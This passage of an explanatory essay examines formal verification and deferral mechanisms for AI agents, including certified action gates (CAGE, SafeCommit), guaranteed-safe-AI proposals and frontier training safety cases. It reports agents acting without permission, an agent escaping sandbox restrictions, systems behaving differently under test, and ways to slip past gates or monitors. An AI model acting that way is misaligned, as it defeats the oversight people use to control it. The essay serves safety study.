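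Deleting data is a more predictable kind of update. If a patient withdraws consent, the hospital may have to retrain the network without that patient's X-rays. Sosnin and colleagues suggest computing in advance the reachable parameter set for removing up to n examples. If every network in the set gives the same answer as the current one on each new case, the hospital could keep using the current network until it has received n requests. The same calculation could show that retraining with the same starting weights, data order and settings would not change a decision to defer.

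The simplest option is to verify each release from scratch, which requires no assumptions about how the update happened. A check that takes a few hours is practical for a system that changes once a month, but less practical for one that learns continuously. A certified region would suit a continuously learning system better.

Each release also needs a new statistical certificate. Using the same test cases for 12 monthly releases requires the same correction as trying 12 thresholds, which raises the number of error-free cases needed for a 5% limit from 59 to 107. If the developers use the test results to improve later releases, the correction is invalid and each release needs fresh cases. If a new release fails either check, or the verifier times out, the operator can keep running the old version, whose proof still holds.

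## Whether such proofs can reach large general-purpose models

Most of the proofs described so far concern networks with a fixed job, such as reading an X-ray or steering a car. A language-model agent, which is a large language model connected to tools such as a file system or a payment service, has a much less definite job. It alternates between writing text, using a tool and reading the result. Its users want it to ask before doing anything whose consequences are unclear. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because testing showed that it pushed ahead on tasks without asking the user for permission, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

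Size is only one of several obstacles to proving that an agent always asks when it should. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains a widely used software-testing library, points out in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a small language model has a few billion parameters, far more than verifiers can usefully handle. In the experiments on VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters, most checks timed out. Even a much faster verifier would still need a specification of what to prove.

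The inputs are hard to specify because text has no equivalent of a small change in brightness. Adding the word "not" can reverse an instruction, while rewriting a whole paragraph may leave its meaning intact. Listing the inputs is also impossible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts that are 100 fragments long.

"Uncertain outcome" also has no agreed formula. A language model's probabilities apply to the next fragment of text, not to the results of an action. An agent could give 99.9% probability to every fragment of a command that deletes a folder, because the wording is obvious, even if someone still needs the folder. An action's effects also unfold over many steps, since each tool's reply becomes part of the next input. Reachability tools can follow a car for 50 control steps because they have equations for its motion, but there are no such equations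 for how a colleague will answer an email.

### The case for guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes obtaining guarantees from three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model.

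The world model is necessary because people care about outcomes, such as whether a car stops in time, not only about the network's outputs. Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to include every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to overestimate what could happen. The guarantee can be a formal proof or a sound upper bound on the probability of harm. When neither is available, they accept an estimate of that bound that converges as the verifier uses more computing power.

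These components suggest a deferral rule that doesn't depend on the network's confidence. The agent proposes an action, and the verifier tries to prove that it cannot lead to a forbidden outcome. The system acts if the verifier finds a proof and defers otherwise. If the world model allows several outcomes and one of them is forbidden, no proof exists, so the system defers. A more cautious world model allows more outcomes, so it causes more deferrals, some of them needless.

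Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful system. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Attackers may be better than testers at finding dangerous inputs, and a system could behave well only when it detects a test. Dalrymple and colleagues draw a comparison with bridge-building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later helped reduce failures to less than 0.4% per decade.

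Their example of a simple empirical guarantee is weaker than it sounds. They conclude that a self-driving car that covers a million miles without needing intervention probably has a failure rate below one per million miles. Establishing that with 95% confidence would take about three million miles without an intervention, and the guarantee would hold only if other drivers kept behaving as they did during the test.

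### Objections and replies

Hatfield-Dodds supports formal verification as one method among several but thinks that many papers claim too much for it. He objects to the three-part plan because "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around". Someone must still show that the world model matches reality. He would rather put the effort into threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why.

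Moving the problem from the network to the world model can help if the world model is easier to check. A car's stopping-distance formula is a small world model that depends on speed, response time and braking rate, all of which engineers can measure. For an agent that writes emails, a cautious world model would have to allow almost any reaction from the recipient. The verifier could then prove very little, and the agent would defer almost every time. The objection is therefore strongest for the most general agents.

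His example of an unrealistic specification comes from Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who proposed requiring DNA synthesis machines to prove that each sequence is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds replies that biologists do not know what much of the genetic material in the human body does, and that such a proof would also require quantum chemistry. A machine could feasibly check each sequence against a list of known pathogens instead and send every match to a biologist, but it would miss any dangerous sequence not on the list.

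Dalrymple and colleagues accept that "harm" and "cause" are hard to formalise. They suggest using several specifications at once, learning a distribution over specifications, or defining harm separately for each setting. Someone must check that a learned specification has learned the right thing, as with a reference network that labels ambiguous roads. Definitions for a particular setting are more promising. "Never delete a file that another user owns" is precise and a program can check it, but it covers only one way an agent can do damage.

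Another proposal is to use AI to write ordinary software with proofs instead of building general agents. Hatfield-Dodds likes the software but doubts that it can replace machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. He also thinks restricting AI to tools would be unstable, because anyone could repeatedly ask a tool which action to take next and carry out its answers. But verified software can also be used alongside a model, to check the actions the model proposes and allow only those that pass.

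### CAGE: checking what a tool returned

In *CAGE*, Delattre, Wang and Cao (2026) built such a gate for agents that act on structured records from tools. Each record has categories, such as its source, and numbers, such as a risk score. The agent proposes an action, and the gate checks whether a policy allows it, using only the record and the proposed action. Malicious text on a web page can therefore influence what the agent proposes, but it can't change the gate's decision on that proposal.

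The uncertainty here is whether the record is right. A stored record may carry an outdated source label or a slightly old score. CAGE therefore allows an action a only if the policy would allow it for every plausible version of the record:

∀s′ ∈ N(s), ∀x′: dist(x, x′) ≤ ε ⇒ the policy allows a for (s′, x′)

Here s is the recorded category and x is the recorded number. N(s) contains s and every category that one labelling error could have confused with it, and ε is the largest error expected in x. The formula resembles local robustness, but it applies to a record with a few fields instead of open-ended text.

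In one example, an agent wants to approve a payment with a risk score of 0.46, labeled as coming from a credit check. The policy allows scores up to 0.60 from credit checks but only up to 0.52 from sanctions screening. Suppose the score could be off by up to 0.10 and the label could be wrong. If only the score is wrong, it is at most 0.56, which is within the credit check limit. If only the label is wrong, 0.46 is within the sanctions screening limit. If both are wrong, the score could be 0.56 when the limit is 0.52, so the gate sends the payment to a person.

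Checking the two errors separately would have missed this, because every score above 0.42 and up to 0.50 passes both separate checks but fails the joint one. Delattre and colleagues also prove that any gate with this guarantee must defer when a plausible error could make the action unsafe, so a better algorithm could not avoid these deferrals without losing the guarantee.

The tests covered three versions of CAGE. CAGE-Exact certifies the policy itself when the policy is a program made of linear inequalities. CAGE-Lip and CAGE-RS are for policies that exist only as labelled examples. They certify a trained network that imitates the policy, so the certificate doesn't rule out mistakes in the imitation.

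CAGE-Exact cleared 57% of decisions on ordinary card transactions and deferred the other 43%. It cleared 46% on system telemetry. The versions for learned policies cleared only 2% to 14%. In another test with card data, a policy written by the researchers allowed 6,032 of 10,000 proposed actions on the recorded values but not on every plausible version of those values. A language model acting as judge approved 92% of these actions, while CAGE-Exact approved none.

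The difference between certifying a policy and certifying an imitation of it was clear in fraud detection, where the "policy" was whether a transaction was really fraudulent. Under attack, CAGE-Lip let through 41% of fraud, not much less than the 48% for an uncertified network. CAGE-RS let through 4.4%, but it certified only 40% of safe transactions, compared with 72% for CAGE-Lip.

Even CAGE-Exact depends on measured limits. Delattre and colleagues chose ε = 0.10 because at least 95% of the errors they measured were smaller, so the radius in the proof is a statistical estimate. For records about the same card, the typical upper range of error passed 0.10 after about ten seconds. As the researchers allowed older records, the whole system's rate of unsafe approvals rose from 1.8% to 7.1%, although the certificate never failed for records within the limits.

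### SafeCommit: checking what an agent remembers

In *SafeCommit*, Akewar and Ranjan (2026) consider agents that act on stored memories. Suppose an agent remembers that a folder holds temporary files and that it should notify a certain address after deleting them. Both memories may be right, but the folder may now hold shared results, or an attacker may have planted the address.

SafeCommit represents each possibility as a "world" and lets the agent act only if the action is safe in every world that remains plausible. Otherwise it looks for a harmless check, such as looking up who owns the folder, that could rule out the worlds where the action is unsafe. If no check is worthwhile, or it reaches its limit on checks, it defers, asks for approval or abandons the action.

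Conformal prediction, which the robots that ask for help used to select plausible actions, here selects the plausible worlds. If α is the permitted calibration error and β the probability that the system never thought of the true world, the guarantee is:

P(unsafe action) ≤ α + β

The calibration cases must have known true worlds and resemble the cases in use. The rules for which actions are safe in each world must also be right. The theorem assumes that the set of worlds is still reliable when the agent acts. Ordinary calibration does not ensure this, because the agent chooses its checks and when to stop. Akewar and Ranjan name such adaptive checking as a problem for further work.

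SafeCommit was tested only in a simulator, with three to six worlds per case and checks that always give the right answer. The target α was 5%.

| Method | Unsafe actions | Deferred | Tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the most plausible world | 41.2% | 0% | 58.8% |
| SafeCommit without checks | 2.5% | 52.8% | 44.7% |
| SafeCommit with up to two checks | 2.6% | 0% | 97.4% |

As with the robots, the guarantee and the percentages refer to all cases, including deferrals. Without checks, SafeCommit acted in 47.2% of cases, so about 5.3% of its actions were unsafe, slightly more than the 5% target.

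The fall in deferrals from 52.8% to 0% is encouraging because it shows that an agent can sometimes resolve its uncertainty instead of deferring to a person. But real checks can fail or mislead, and real situations have more than six possibilities.

Omitting the true world from those the system considers is a more serious problem. When Akewar and Ranjan did this in about 10% of cases, unsafe actions rose to 10.1%, and the system still never deferred. It had no grounds to defer when an action was safe in every world it considered.

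### What escapes a gate

Both certificates cover one decision at a time. If each action has an independent 2.6% chance of being unsafe, an agent that takes 20 actions has a 41% chance of at least one unsafe action. Keeping the total risk below 5% without assuming independence would require limiting each action's risk to 0.25%. The conformal method would then need at least 399 calibration cases.

Actions that are safe individually can also be harmful together. A gate that allows payments up to €1,000 would allow 50 payments of €900 to the same stranger. A designer could add a limit on the daily total, but only by anticipating this kind of harm. Delattre and colleagues list accumulation over several turns and the choice of tools among the things CAGE does not certify.

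A gate also cannot stop actions that bypass it. Delattre and colleagues assume complete mediation, meaning that every action passes through the gate, but this assumption can fail in practice. According to thezvi, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. Proving complete mediation would require a model of the operating system and the network that includes every possible route out.

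Some harmful outputs are not structured actions. For example, an agent can give a user bad medical advice through conversation alone, and neither gate has a policy for judging that advice. The person who receives a deferral may also approve a harmful action after reading a misleading summary from the agent.

### How developers argue for safety

Developers of the largest models rely mostly on evidence other than proofs, which they have begun to organise into safety cases, a practice that comes from safety-critical industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The argument can draw on proofs, but also on tests, expert judgement and rules for how people work.

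OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes that any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a grader scores the results, should require structured safety documentation to continue. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* points out that the guidelines cover this stage of training but not the deployment of the finished model.

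One of the measures is a form of deferral. A monitor watches the agents during training and alerts a person when it detects dangerous behaviour. According to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time. This is the same kind of fallback as the car braking when its driver doesn't respond.

Formal methods could verify parts of several measures in the guidelines, but each measure also depends on something that only tests or human judgement can support.

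| Measure | What a proof could establish | What would still rest on tests or judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Pause after an unanswered alert | The control software always pauses the run once the time limit passes | The monitor raises an alert when an agent misbehaves |
| Hide the model's written reasoning from automated graders | The training code never passes this text to a grader | The reasoning remains a reliable sign of what the model will do |
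| Keep agents inside a sandbox | The access rules block every route in a stated model of the network | The model of the network leaves out no route |
| Store transcripts so that nobody can alter them | The storage software rejects every attempt to overwrite a record | The transcripts include everything the agents did |
| Give each senior reviewer a veto | The run cannot start without every approval | The reviewers recognise a weak argument |

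The parts that can be proved concern ordinary software, which is much smaller than the model and has clear rules. The claims in the last column mostly concern the model's behaviour or whether a list is complete. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* welcomes the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. It raises a concern about arguments that work by listing risks, which would fail if the list left one out.

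OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes using several layers of protection so that if one fails, others can still prevent or limit harm. During training, OpenAI depends mainly on sandboxes and monitoring because it can't yet fully rely on the model to act as people intend. But the layers may not fail independently, because an agent skilled enough to escape a sandbox may also be better at avoiding the monitor.

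Outside assessors are also examining claims about the model itself. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, will assess whether training gave models an incentive to work covertly against their developers, whether strong tests provoke such behaviour, whether it has occurred during internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. Its evidence includes training data, test results and records of internal use. Nobody has an accepted formal definition of "working covertly against developers", so a formal verifier could not decide these questions even for a much smaller model.

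A safety case can still have a theorem at its centre. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) concerns training in which AI systems argue against each other and a judge rewards the better argument. The developer has to defend four claims:

1. Training has approximately reached an equilibrium, in which no debater could gain much by changing its strategy.
2. At such an equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases.
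3. The error rate stays below a stated limit during deployment, while training continues.
4. A system with that error rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

Mathematics can support the claim about errors at equilibrium, provided that human judgements reward correct answers reliably enough. Whether a particular training run has reached an equilibrium must be established separately for that run. A zero-knowledge proof could show that the developer carried out the declared training steps, but not that those steps led to an equilibrium.

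The claim about unacceptable outcomes depends on what the system is allowed to do. If one wrong action could delete a hospital's records, even a very low error rate may be too high. A small verified gate that sends every irreversible action to a person would make this claim easier to defend, because an error by the model could then cause such harm only if the person approved the action or the action bypassed the gate.
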